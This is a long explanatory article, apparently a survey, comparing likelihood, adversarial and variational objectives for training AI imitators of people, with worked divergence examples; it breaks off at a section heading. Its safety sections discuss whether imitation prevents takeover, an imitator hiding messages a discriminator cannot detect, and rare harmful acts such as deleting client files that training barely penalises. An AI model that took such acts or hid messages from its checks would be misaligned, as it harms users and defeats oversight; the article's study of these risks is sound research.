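# Training AI to imitate people: likelihood, adversarial and variational objectives compared

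## What it means to imitate a person faithfully, and three ways to train for it

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from records of how an expert acted. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, gives the field's main objective as replicating the expert's behaviour. The expert is often a person. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and that translation systems copy human translators. Language models also imitate people, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote.

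The model in training, the imitator, can stand in for one person or for people in general. Researchers want imitators so they can test chatbots on simulated users and pilot surveys. In AI safety, researchers are also interested in imitation as a goal that might be safe to give a very capable system. All of these uses depend on how closely the imitator matches the human, which is different from how useful its answers are. The match depends heavily on the training objective, the quantity that training increases or decreases. Maximum likelihood training raises the probability that the imitator assigns to what people actually produced. Adversarial training teaches a second model to tell the imitator's outputs from human ones, and trains the imitator to make them harder to tell apart. Variational training also raises the probability of human outputs, but it does so through hidden variables, such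 as a plan that the person never wrote down.

### The task

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the task in a way that fits most later work. On each round, the system receives a question x in natural language and must output the kind of answer y that one particular human would give. It trains on a large collection of that human's earlier answers, each paired with its question: (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The "question" can be a survey item, a chat message or a program with a bug in it.

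The human distribution, p(y|x), is the probability that the person gives answer y in situation x. The probability that the imitator gives the same answer is q(y|x). A perfectly faithful imitator has q(y|x) = p(y|x) for every situation and every answer.

We can observe p only through samples, usually a single answer per question, because people rarely face the same question twice under the same conditions. It also depends on what x contains. A person answers partly from memory and mood, which the imitator cannot access. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggested picturing the person operating the AI by remote control, and predicting what they do from the inputs that the AI itself has. Whatever x leaves out then appears in p as randomness. Including more information in x reduces this randomness. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, for example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues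 (2026) trained models to write as a particular chat or Reddit user would, and included that user's earlier messages in x.

### Answering well, and copying one recorded answer

A good answer can be a poor imitation of what a person would say. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, compared two ways of simulating a chatbot's user. They asked GPT-4o, which was trained to be a helpful assistant, to play the user, and they trained a small model on what users typed in about 344,000 conversations. On a measure of how varied the wording was across 2,000 opening messages, real users scored 94.0%, the small model 94.6% and GPT-4o 74.4%. Better assistants were worse simulators, because real users are vague, brief and inconsistent in ways that assistant training removes. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in the newer GPT-5, whose wordy, hedged replies read like an assistant's.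 It scored little better for human-likeness than an untuned model with 8 billion parameters.

Reproducing the one answer on record is a different goal again, because the same person in the same situation could have said many things, as Wang and colleagues stress. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this variation by having Americans answer the same survey questions and play the same economic games for real money twice, two weeks apart. A subset of 200 people repeated 80% of their survey answers but only 53% of their choices in the games. The researchers also simulated each person twice by prompting a language model with the person's interview, either alone or together with their survey answers. The simulations repeated 95–96% of the survey answers and 87–89% of the game choices. Some of the human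 variation must be real change over the two weeks, so the comparison overstates how erratic people are at any one moment, but the simulations still look far too consistent.

Agreement with a person's recorded answers is the wrong measure of faithful imitation because it can favor an unfaithful imitator. Suppose a person says yes to a question 80% of the time, more or less at random. An imitator that always says yes will match the recorded answer 80% of the time, but a faithful imitator, which says yes with probability 0.8, will match it only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

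### Imitation as a safety method

The safety case for imitation starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want. Taylor and colleagues thought it close to impossible to write by hand an objective that captures what people want from a general-purpose AI. Having the system learn those wishes is also hard, because it might learn something that resembles them but differs in a situation nobody has encountered yet. They proposed that the system instead aim to "do what a trusted human would have done" given some time to think. If a system optimized that objective correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had had the system's capabilities.

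Christiano called such a system a copycat, and its appeal is that it never does anything its user would not do. Another of his essays, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, adds a reason for comfort about adversarial training, which is that the imitator optimizes only for its result in a game of guessing who produced what, and nothing in the procedure optimizes for an effect on the outside world. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the argument most directly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did, so a system that did both would be a terrible imitation of any human and easy to tell from one. Most of the counterarguments they try to rebut describe a subroutine that takes over the imitator's behaviour for its own ends.

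All of this depends on the imitation being good. Cohen and Hutter consider it likely that an advanced imitator will imitate well, but Christiano was less sure. He argued that most realistic systems will be unable to match a human exactly in any rich domain, so their behavior will depend on which inexact match scores highest under the training objective. For example, a person might stack blocks quickly in 95% of attempts and knock them over in the rest, while a robot can stack them only slowly. Because the person sometimes fails but never stacks slowly, the robot's best imitation by many natural measures of similarity is to fail every time.

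Taylor and colleagues, who credit Christiano with strongly influencing their treatment of imitation, asked whether there is a measurable objective on which a system scores better whenever it imitates the human better. They warned that a carelessly worded goal could reward the system for operating on the trusted human's brain to find out what that person would have done. They left the question open, and named generative adversarial models and variational autoencoders as candidate methods.

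### Three objectives

Language models make the question concrete, because they produce an answer in small steps. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. To sample an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker. Running it again can give a different answer. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₖ is the product of the steps:

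q(y|x) = q(w₁|x) · q(w₂|x, w₁) · … · q(wₖ|x, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09. Products of thousands of such numbers become unmanageably small, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of 0.09 is about −2.4, measured in nats.

Maximum likelihood uses this number directly. Training adjusts the imitator's parameters to make the following sum as large as possible:

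L(q) = log q(y₁|x₁) + log q(y₂|x₂) + … + log q(yₙ|xₙ)

Papers on language models usually call this supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues class it with methods that match a single recorded response. That describes each term of the objective but is misleading about the sum, which rewards matching how often the person gives each answer. For the person who says yes eight times in ten, an imitator that gives yes a probability of 0.8 scores −0.50 nats per answer on average, while one that gives it 0.99 scores −0.93. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best-scoring q is equal to p. The objective doesn't score what the imitator produces when it runs on its own.

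Adversarial training does look. Its second model, the discriminator D, receives a question and an answer and outputs a probability that the answer came from the human. The two models play a game over one quantity, which the discriminator's training raises and the imitator's training lowers:

V(q, D) = E_p[log D(x, y)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x, y))]

Here E_p means the average over answers from the person, and E_q the average over answers sampled from the imitator. For a fixed imitator, the best discriminator outputs p(y|x) / (p(y|x) + q(y|x)). *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to analyse its own version of the game. If the person gives some answer 3% of the time and the imitator gives it 9% of the time, that discriminator outputs 0.25. When q equals p, it outputs 0.5 for every answer and does no better than chance. Training this way doesn't require knowing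 p, because both averages can be estimated from samples.

Text brings a complication. An image generator can use the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to nudge each pixel to look more human, but a token cannot change by a small amount. Researchers therefore treat the discriminator's output as a reward R(x, y) and train the imitator by policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. The average reward is the sum of q(y|x) · R(x, y) over all possible answers. Since the gradient of q equals q times the gradient of log q, the gradient of that sum is itself an average over the imitator's own samples:

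∇ E_q[R(x, y)] = E_q[R(x, y) · ∇ log q(y|x)]

In practice, a program samples several answers to the same question, scores each one, and subtracts the group's mean score. It then makes answers that scored above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. If four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean is 0.3, so the probability of the last answer is raised strongly and the probabilities of the first two are lowered. Maximum likelihood has a gradient of the same form, except that the answers come from the human and all carry equal weight. Policy-gradient training is on-policy, meaning it learns from the current imitator's outputs, so an answer the imitator never samples is never rewarded, however often the person gives it.

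The adversarial game works only if the reward keeps changing. Under a fixed reward, no mixture of answers can average more than the single best-scoring answer, and nothing in the objective preserves the person's variety. A discriminator that keeps training can in principle correct this, because when the imitator gives an answer too often, q rises above p for that answer and its score drops below one half. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe their discriminator as a reward model that evolves along with the imitator. Their method copies another language model instead of a person, but the same approach applies to both. According to *SODA* (2026), before adversarial training begins, the imitator goes through one pass of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the discriminator gets its own warm-up. Wang and colleagues instead take their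 reward from a fixed judge model, a language model that compares the imitator's answer with the real one.

Variational training returns to likelihood and adds a latent variable z, something unobserved on which the answer depends, such as a train of thought. The probability of an answer is now a sum over every z that could have led to it, q(y|x) = Σ q(z|x) · q(y|x, z), and there are far too many trains of thought to add up. The way round this is a helper distribution r(z|x, y), which looks at the finished answer and proposes which z probably lay behind it. For any choice of r,

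log q(y|x) ≥ E_r[log q(y|x, z) + log q(z|x) − log r(z|x, y)]

The right-hand side is the variational bound, or ELBO. Estimating it requires only samples of z, and training maximizes it in place of the likelihood. Suppose two trains of thought are equally likely, and the person's answer has probability 0.2 after one and 0.02 after the other. The answer's true probability is then 0.11, and its log is −2.21 nats. If r gives each train of thought probability one half whatever the answer is, the bound is −2.76 nats. If r gives the first its correct probability given the answer, 10/11, the bound equals the true log probability.

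Wang and colleagues use a simple method related to this one as a baseline in their experiments. The imitator writes out its reasoning without seeing the recorded answer, and its reward is the log-probability of that answer given the reasoning. Apart from a correction for length, this is also a lower bound on the likelihood, of the looser kind.

### Arbital's comparison

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a short page on Arbital, is an early comparison of these methods as ways to imitate a human. Arbital is a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. The page compares adversarial training with what it calls retrodiction, in which the imitator outputs a representation of a distribution and is scored on the estimated log-probability of the human's actual answer. It gives variational autoencoders as one example of retrodiction, and plain maximum likelihood also fits the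 description.

The page gives two arguments for adversarial training. If the person always solves a certain kind of puzzle and the imitator cannot, a discriminator that can check solutions will detect the difference. And if an efficient way of imitating the person exists, the imitator can earn a good score by using it. The disadvantage is that the imitator may differ from the person in important ways that the discriminator cannot detect, such as a message hidden in a picture.

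Retrodiction avoids the problem of hidden messages, because the more probability the imitator assigns to doctored pictures, the less it can assign to the person's real ones. But its score is hard to interpret in absolute terms. A score of −200 nats on a long answer could come from a perfect imitator of an unpredictable person or a poor imitator of a predictable one, and nobody knows how unpredictable the person really is. Also, behaviour that is easy to produce may not be easy to score. Taylor and colleagues had a related worry that variational autoencoders could efficiently imitate only "reversible" ways of arriving at an answer.

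The page supports its comparison with two invented examples and no experiment, and its case for adversarial training assumes a capable discriminator. Taylor and colleagues noted that a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content will train the imitator only in grammar. Experiments on language models can still test the comparison's predictions. An imitator that maximizes likelihood should be able to score well while failing at something the person always gets right, and one trained against a discriminator should be able to reach a perfect score without behaving as the person does.

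## How each objective scores the same mistakes

An imitator can differ from a person by doing things the person never does or by leaving out things the person does. Suppose a question has four possible answers. The person usually says A or B, occasionally says C and never says D. Imitator S copies the person 90% of the time and says D the other 10%. Imitator T never says C, and splits C's probability between A and B in proportion to how often the person says each.

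| Answer | Person | Imitator S | Imitator T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.474 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |

Which of them imitates the person better depends on the divergence used to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. All the divergences below are zero when the imitator matches the person exactly and positive otherwise. Training averages them over many questions, but one question is enough to show how they differ.

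### Likelihood and the two directions of KL

Forward KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages over the answers that the person gives:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y|x) · log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

Maximum likelihood training minimizes this quantity, because the average score of an imitator on the person's answers splits into two parts:

E_p[log q(y|x)] = E_p[log p(y|x)] − KL(p||q)

Training cannot change the first part, which depends only on how predictable the person is. In the example it is −0.856 nats, the score of a perfect imitator. S gives each of the person's answers nine-tenths of the right probability, so its forward KL is log(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats and its score is −0.961. The Arbital page objected that a likelihood score doesn't separate these two parts. The forward KL would also be the same whether D was a harmless slip or a dangerous instruction.

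Forward KL is infinite for T, because the person sometimes says C and T gives it zero probability. Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty is finite and grows slowly as that probability shrinks. If T said C one time in a thousand, its forward KL would be 0.148 nats, and at one time in a million it would be 0.49 nats.

Reverse KL swaps the roles and averages over the answers that the imitator gives:

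KL(q||p) = Σ q(y|x) · log[q(y|x) / p(y|x)]

Now S has the infinite divergence, because it produces D and the person never does. If the person said D one time in a million, S's divergence would still be 1.06 nats. T's divergence is log(1/0.95) = 0.051 nats. T never produces C, so C drops out of the sum, and the omission affects the divergence only through T's slight excess of A and B.

Reverse KL is hard to train on directly because its formula needs p(y|x) for answers the imitator generated, and a collection of the person's answers doesn't supply those probabilities. In *How (not) to Train Your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) therefore treats reverse KL as an ideal and looks for a trainable objective that behaves like it.

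### What a perfect discriminator measures

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the adversarial game and worked out which divergence it minimizes. Take a fixed imitator and a single answer, with probability p from the person and q from the imitator. If the discriminator outputs D for that answer, the answer contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V, the quantity that the discriminator's training raises. The slope of this expression is p/D − q/(1 − D). It is positive for small D, negative for large D, and zero at

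D = p / (p + q)

The best discriminator against S therefore outputs 0.526 for A, B and C, and 0 for D. The best one against T outputs 0.487 for A and B, and 1 for C.

The next step is to put this D back into V. Let m = (p + q)/2 be an even mixture of the person and the imitator. Then p/(p + q) is half of p/m, and q/(p + q) is half of q/m, so each of the two averages in V gives a KL divergence minus log 2:

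V = KL(p||m) + KL(q||m) − log 4 = 2 · JS(p, q) − log 4

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS(p, q), is the mean of KL(p||m) and KL(q||m), where m is the average of p and q. Training the imitator lowers V, which also lowers this divergence if the discriminator is perfect. The divergence is always finite because m is at least half of p and half of q everywhere. Its maximum is log 2, or 0.693 nats, when the person and the imitator have no answers in common.

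| Divergence, in nats | Imitator S | Imitator T |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.105 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0.051 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.036 | 0.018 |

*How to Train your Generative Models?*, Huszár's blog post about the same work, interprets the Jensen–Shannon numbers concretely. An observer sees one answer, which comes from the person if a fair coin lands heads and from the imitator if it lands tails. The divergence is how much information the answer gives about the toss. The result of the toss contains 0.693 nats of information, so an answer reveals about 5% of it when the imitator is S and 2.5% when it is T. An ideal observer would guess the toss correctly 55% of the time with S and 52.5% with T.

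T scores better only because its error is smaller. If S said D 5% of the time instead of 10%, its Jensen–Shannon divergence would be the same as T's. Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises adding a 5% behaviour and dropping a 5% behaviour equally, whereas each direction of KL gives one of these errors an infinite penalty and the other a finite one.

### Choosing the divergence through the reward

KL and Jensen–Shannon are both f-divergences, which have the form Σ q · f(p/q) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Taking f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) showed that adversarial training can work with any f-divergence. This is possible because a perfect discriminator gives the ratio of the two probabilities, since D/(1 − D) = p/q. A designer can then choose the divergence by choosing how to turn that ratio into a reward.

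| Reward for an answer | Divergence that a small update reduces |
|---|---|
| D/(1 − D) | Forward KL |
| log[D/(1 − D)] | Reverse KL |
| −log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon |

The first row means that an adversarial method can also do maximum likelihood. But *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks (GANs), points out that in practice a few samples dominate the training signal. Suppose again that T says C one time in a thousand. Each C then gets a reward of 50, while each A or B gets 0.95, but a batch of a few hundred answers usually contains no C, so T learns nothing about C from it. If T never says C, it never gets the reward for C, and the infinite forward KL has no effect on training.

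The reverse KL reward has the opposite problem. With a perfect discriminator, everything S produces would earn minus infinity. Damani and colleagues multiply the discriminator's reward by a check on whether the answer is correct. They wanted a reward that was never negative or extreme, so they used the discriminator's output D itself, which lies between 0 and 1. Maximizing the average of D minimizes another f-divergence, called Vincze–Le Cam.

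### Covering and seeking

Training a flexible enough model under any of these divergences would correct the mistakes of S and T. Mistakes are harder to correct when the class of models is misspecified, meaning that no available imitator matches the person. Suppose a driver steers around a tree in the road, passing about 3 metres to its left half the time and about 3 metres to its right the other half, with a standard deviation of half a metre on each side. The imitator can represent the car's sideways position only as a single bell curve.

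The curve with the lowest forward KL has the same overall mean and variance as the driver's positions, so it is centred on the tree with a standard deviation of about 3 metres. A car whose position is drawn from this curve passes within a metre of the tree's centre about one time in four, compared with about one in 30,000 for the driver. The curve with the lowest reverse KL is centred on one side of the tree, with a standard deviation of about half a metre. A car that uses this curve avoids the tree as reliably as the driver does but never takes the other route.

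| Divergence, in nats | Curve over both routes | Curve on one route |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.1 | 35 |
| Reverse KL | 5.8 | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.30 | 0.22 |

A peak in a distribution is called a mode, so researchers describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. Jensen–Shannon gives the single route a better score here, though by a much smaller margin than reverse KL. It fell between the two in a milder case, where Nowozin and colleagues fitted one bell curve to a mixture of bell curves. The best fit had a mean of 1.01 under forward KL, 1.31 under Jensen–Shannon and 1.58 under reverse KL, and the standard deviation shrank in the same order, from 1.83 to 1.75 to 1.63. They also scored each trained model on all the divergences, and the best model on each divergence was the one trained on it.

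Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, expected the same pattern in text and robot behaviour. A model with too little capacity, trained by maximum likelihood, would put most of its probability on outputs that lie between the human ones, such as nonsensical sentences. An adversarially trained model would fill in as many modes as it could and leave the gaps between them empty, but its output would be less varied. How far this applies to a language model depends on what the model lacks. Unlike a bell curve, it can give high probability to two different next words without giving any to the words "between" them, so its misspecification must have another source, such as a skill that the person has and the model doesn't.

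In Christiano's block-stacking example, the person stacks the blocks quickly 95% of the time and fails the other 5%. The robot lacks the skill to stack quickly, so it can only stack slowly or fail, and all three divergences can favor always failing. Reverse KL is infinite for slow stacking, because the person never does it, and 3.0 nats for always failing. Jensen–Shannon is 0.69 nats for slow stacking and 0.59 for always failing. Forward KL is infinite for both, but if the robot could stack quickly one time in a thousand, maximum likelihood would make it fail on all its other attempts. Every f-divergence compares the probability of each outcome separately, so it doesn't account for slow stacking being closer to what the person was trying to do.

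### Huszár's argument about realistic samples

In the mid-2010s, adversarially trained image generators produced sharper pictures than those trained by likelihood or by a variational bound. Huszár's explanation starts from how people judge samples, which is by looking at them one at a time. He assumed that a sample looks wrong to the extent that it surprises the viewer, and that the viewer has an accurate sense of what is natural. The surprise is then −log p(y|x), and a generator that wants to pass as human should make its average as small as possible over its own outputs. A generator could win at this by always producing the single most probable output. To prevent that, Huszár added a term that rewards variety, the entropy of q, and the sum of the two is reverse KL:

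KL(q||p) = −E_q[log p(y|x)] + E_q[log q(y|x)]

Maximum likelihood minimizes KL(p‖q), where p is the data distribution and q is the model's, so it gives little penalty to outputs that a viewer would find bizarre. When the model is misspecified, Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves more like the reverse, KL(q‖p), and Huszár concluded that this is why adversarial samples look better.

An imitator can look more natural than the person without being faithful. In the example, the person's own answers have an average surprise of 0.856 nats. T's answers average 0.743, because T never gives the surprising answer C, and an imitator that always said A would average 0.693. By this standard, both look more natural than the person. Only the entropy term favours variety, and Huszár added it by hand; it does not follow from how viewers judge single samples.

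Huszár also proposed a way to move between the two directions of KL. In the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mixture contains a share π of the person's answers instead of one half:

JS_π(p, q) = π · KL(p||m) + (1 − π) · KL(q||m), where m = π · p + (1 − π) · q

This is approximately π times forward KL when π is close to 0, and (1 − π) times reverse KL when π is close to 1, so the ranking of S and T changes with π. At π = 0.1, S is slightly better, with 0.0100 nats against 0.0116 for T. T is better by a factor of two at π = 0.5 and by a factor of almost five at π = 0.9. Training on this divergence only requires setting the proportion of human answers in the discriminator's training data to π. (The paper's prose reverses this proportion, contradicting its own formula.) Huszár illustrated the effect of π by fitting a bell curve to two-dimensional data, but did not study whether adversarial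 training is still reliable when the proportions are unequal.

Later evidence weakened the explanation that Jensen–Shannon makes the pictures sharp, but didn't affect the mathematics. Nowozin and colleagues trained the same image generator on pictures of classrooms with three different objectives, including forward KL, and found the results equally realistic. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* rejected the explanation, which its author had once believed, for two reasons. GANs trained to minimize forward KL still produced sharp pictures from only a few modes. GANs also often produced fewer modes than the model could represent, whereas reverse KL favours keeping as many as it can represent. The tutorial attributed the missing modes to the training procedure and gave no firm explanation for the sharpness.

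### When the choice of divergence matters

All three divergences are zero only when q equals p. They therefore all select the same imitator if the model class contains a perfect match, data is unlimited and optimization is perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states this result for the original adversarial game. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that training makes q equal p also assumes that the discriminator becomes perfect at every step and that training adjusts the probabilities directly rather than through a network's parameters.

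So the choice of objective matters only when one of these conditions fails, and each can fail separately. The model class fails in the driver and block-stacking robot examples. There can also be too little data. If a training set holds 20 of the person's answers, there is a 36% chance that none of them is C, in which case the imitator with the highest likelihood never says C. Optimization fails when T has stopped producing C and on-policy training cannot bring it back.

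### Training need not follow the named divergence

In practice, adversarial training may not even approximately minimize the divergence named in the theory. Most implementations replace the reward −log(1 − D) with log D, as Goodfellow and colleagues recommended. Early in training, the discriminator easily spots the imitator's outputs, so D is close to zero for all of them. Outputs with D = 0.001 and D = 0.01 then get almost the same reward under the original formula (0.001 and 0.010) but very different rewards under the replacement (−6.9 and −4.6). *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (Poole, 2016) found that the replacement targets a mode-seeking divergence that resembles reverse KL.

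*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) showed that the training path can also differ from the theory. The researchers generated data along a straight line in a high-dimensional space and started the imitator on a parallel line. Because the two lines never meet, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of 0.693 however close they are, so its slope is zero and can't guide the imitator towards the data. A GAN with the log D reward moved onto the right line anyway. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the divergence describes where the game can settle but explains little about how training gets there.

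Experiments on simulated robots support the same conclusion. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) and *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) both classify existing methods by the divergence they minimise. Behavioural cloning, which is maximum likelihood applied to actions, minimises forward KL, and GAIL, the best-known adversarial method, minimises Jensen–Shannon divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues then tested whether the direction of KL explains why adversarial methods do better with few demonstrations. With four demonstrations of a running robot, behavioural cloning scored −62, while adversarial methods based on reverse and forward KL scored 8,043 and 7,924 respectively. They attributed the gain to the adversarial methods matching the situations the demonstrator gets into as well as the actions taken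 there, rather than to the direction of KL. They added that a proper test of the direction would need demonstrators with several distinct styles of behaviour.

The name "forward KL" is also only partly accurate for the method in that experiment. Its reward is −(p/q) · log(p/q), and the average of this reward against a perfect discriminator is the negative of forward KL. But each update treats the discriminator as fixed, which can reverse the direction of the update. If a person says yes half the time and the imitator says yes 60% of the time, "yes" earns 0.15 and "no" earns −0.28, so the next update makes the imitator say yes even more often. The tutorial's reward, p/q, gives "yes" 0.83 and "no" 1.25, so the imitator says yes less often. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that their reward favours behaviour that is slightly rarer in the demonstrator than in the imitator, and suggested that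 the imitator covers the demonstrator's behaviour from the outside in.

In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that a reward correspond to a divergence. They had a language model write and recombine candidate reward formulas, trained an imitator with each one on a simple video game, and kept the formulas that brought the imitator's behaviour closest to the demonstrator's. On other games and simulated robots, the winning formula did better overall than the rewards derived from forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, but training with it is not guaranteed to converge.

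## Training by maximum likelihood, and the errors it leaves almost free

Maximum likelihood is the usual way to train an imitator, and often the first stage of other methods. Training normally starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text, so the set of human answers can be fairly small. In *Stick to What You Know*, for example, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,468 crowd-sourced questions and answers.

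### The procedure

Suppose the person answered a question with "I walked home". The training program gives the imitator the question and looks up the probability the imitator assigns to "I" as the first token. Then it gives the imitator the question followed by "I" and looks up the probability of "walked", and so on up to the end marker. The imitator always continues the person's words, even where it gave a different token the highest probability. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

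The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the imitator assigns to it. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Each training step changes the imitator's parameters slightly to lower this loss, which is the same as raising the likelihood.

An imitator can memorize its training answers, so its loss on them can keep falling long after it has stopped improving. Developers therefore set some answers aside and stop training when the loss on these held-out answers stops falling. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the extreme case, a lookup table of training images that produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new ones.

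After training, a program samples answers from the imitator. Most sampling programs have a temperature setting, t, which changes the probability of each token w before the draw:

qₜ(w) = q(w)^(1/t) / Σᵥ q(v)^(1/t)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) points out that a temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the likeliest tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the likeliest one. If an imitator has correctly learned that a person says yes 80% of the time, it says yes 80% of the time at temperature 1, but 88% at 0.7 and 94% at 0.5, so faithful imitation requires a temperature of 1.

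Maximum likelihood is popular because it needs only recorded answers, with no second model or reward. Training minimizes a single quantity, so it is more stable than a game between two models. It also heavily penalizes omissions. If the person gives an answer to which the imitator assigned one chance in a million, that answer alone has a loss of 13.8 nats.

Another advantage is calibration, meaning that the imitator's probabilities match how often things happen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple argument for it. Take all the outputs to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. If the person produces outputs from this group more often than the model does, scaling up the group's probabilities would lower the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on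 multiple-choice questions after likelihood training and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Junk in long outputs

Calibration of this kind still leaves room for large errors. Theis and colleagues describe an extreme one, crediting the argument to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model g and mix it with a source of pure noise n, so that 99% of outputs are noise:

q(y|x) = 0.01 · g(y|x) + 0.99 · n(y|x)

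The mixture gives every human answer at least one-hundredth of the probability that g does, so its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than g's. By comparison, the log-likelihoods of different models on 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands of nats. In text, if the loss averages 2 nats per token, a 2,000-token answer has a loss of 4,000 nats, and the noise adds at most about a tenth of a percent.

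Teacher forcing explains how such a bad imitator can score so well. Suppose the noise picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Before the answer starts, the odds are 99 to 1 that the output will be noise. A typical human token is about 6,800 times more likely under g than under the noise, so after one human token the odds are about 68 to 1 in favor of g. From then on the mixture predicts almost as well as g, and nearly all of the 4.61 nats come from the first token. When the imitator runs on its own, no human token shifts the odds, so it produces noise 99% of the time.

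If the 99% consists of copies of training examples instead of noise, almost every output looks real, and the likelihood is again at most 4.61 nats below that of g. Theis and colleagues concluded that a model's likelihood and how real its samples look are largely independent.

The example shows how much noise a score can hide, but it is little evidence of what training tends to produce. A flexible imitator can lower its loss by up to 4.61 nats per answer by dropping the noise, so training would normally remove it. The noise would also be obvious in short answers, since a perfect imitator of the person who says yes 80% of the time has a loss of only 0.50 nats per answer. The risk is in comparing imitators on long outputs, where one can beat another by 5 nats and still produce junk nearly every time. Huszár thought this weak penalty on outputs the data never contains would explain why the recurrent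 networks of 2015 often generated sequences unlike anything in their training data.

### Rare acts that the person never takes

Rare bad behavior adds even less to the loss. Suppose an imitator matches the person perfectly, except that one time in a thousand it does something the person would never do, such as deleting a client's files. It then gives each human act 0.999 times the correct probability, which raises the loss by −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats per decision. Over a thousand such decisions, though, the imitator has a 63% chance of misbehaving this way at least once.

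Held-out loss is too noisy to reveal an error of this size. If scores vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average over a million answers has a standard error of 0.001 nats. More training data helps slowly. It takes about 3,000 recorded decisions without the act to rule out, with 95% confidence and from the record alone, that the person takes it one time in a thousand. For anything rarer, the imitator depends on generalizing correctly from other behavior.

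Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that when nothing can be generalized from the training data, almost all the probability an imitator places on new statements falls on hallucinations. They build on a model by Kalai and Vempala in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data could produce, and a hallucination is any other statement. When the source is one person, a hallucination is something that person would never say. The theorem assumes that facts are a tiny share of all possible statements, and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be a fact. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem as long as the imitator still says new things. The assumption of equal likelihood is very strong, because language models do learn patterns that separate likely new sentences from unlikely ones. The result therefore applies best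 to arbitrary details such as names and dates.

Cohen and Hutter's safety argument is that a catastrophic imitator would be a terrible imitation. This holds for an imitator that reliably causes catastrophes, but causing one in a thousand runs barely lowers an imitator's likelihood. The argument is stronger for disasters that require many separate steps. If a plan needs three independent acts with probability 0.001 each, the imitator completes it one time in a billion. This protection disappears if the steps are linked, so that an imitator that takes one is likely to take the rest.

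### A score that cannot reveal a missing skill

Arbital uses Sudoku as an example of a likelihood score that is hard to interpret. Suppose the person always solves the puzzle and the imitator can't. The puzzle has 50 blank squares, and the imitator can only narrow each one down to two digits. It gives each correct digit probability one half, so its score is 50 · log 0.5, or −34.7 nats. It would complete the grid correctly about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

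Now suppose that another person can't solve Sudoku either, and fills each blank by tossing a coin between the same two digits. A perfect imitator of this person also scores −34.7 nats. To tell from the score that the first imitator has failed, you have to know that the first person always finds the unique solution, so a perfect imitator of that person would score 0.

Teacher forcing makes the failure harder to see. As the program reveals the person's digits, the remaining squares become easier, and the last blank in a row follows by elimination. A real non-solver would therefore score better than −34.7 nats without being any better at solving a puzzle by itself. Comparing several imitators helps reveal the failure only if one of them can solve Sudoku.

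### Guessing when the person knew

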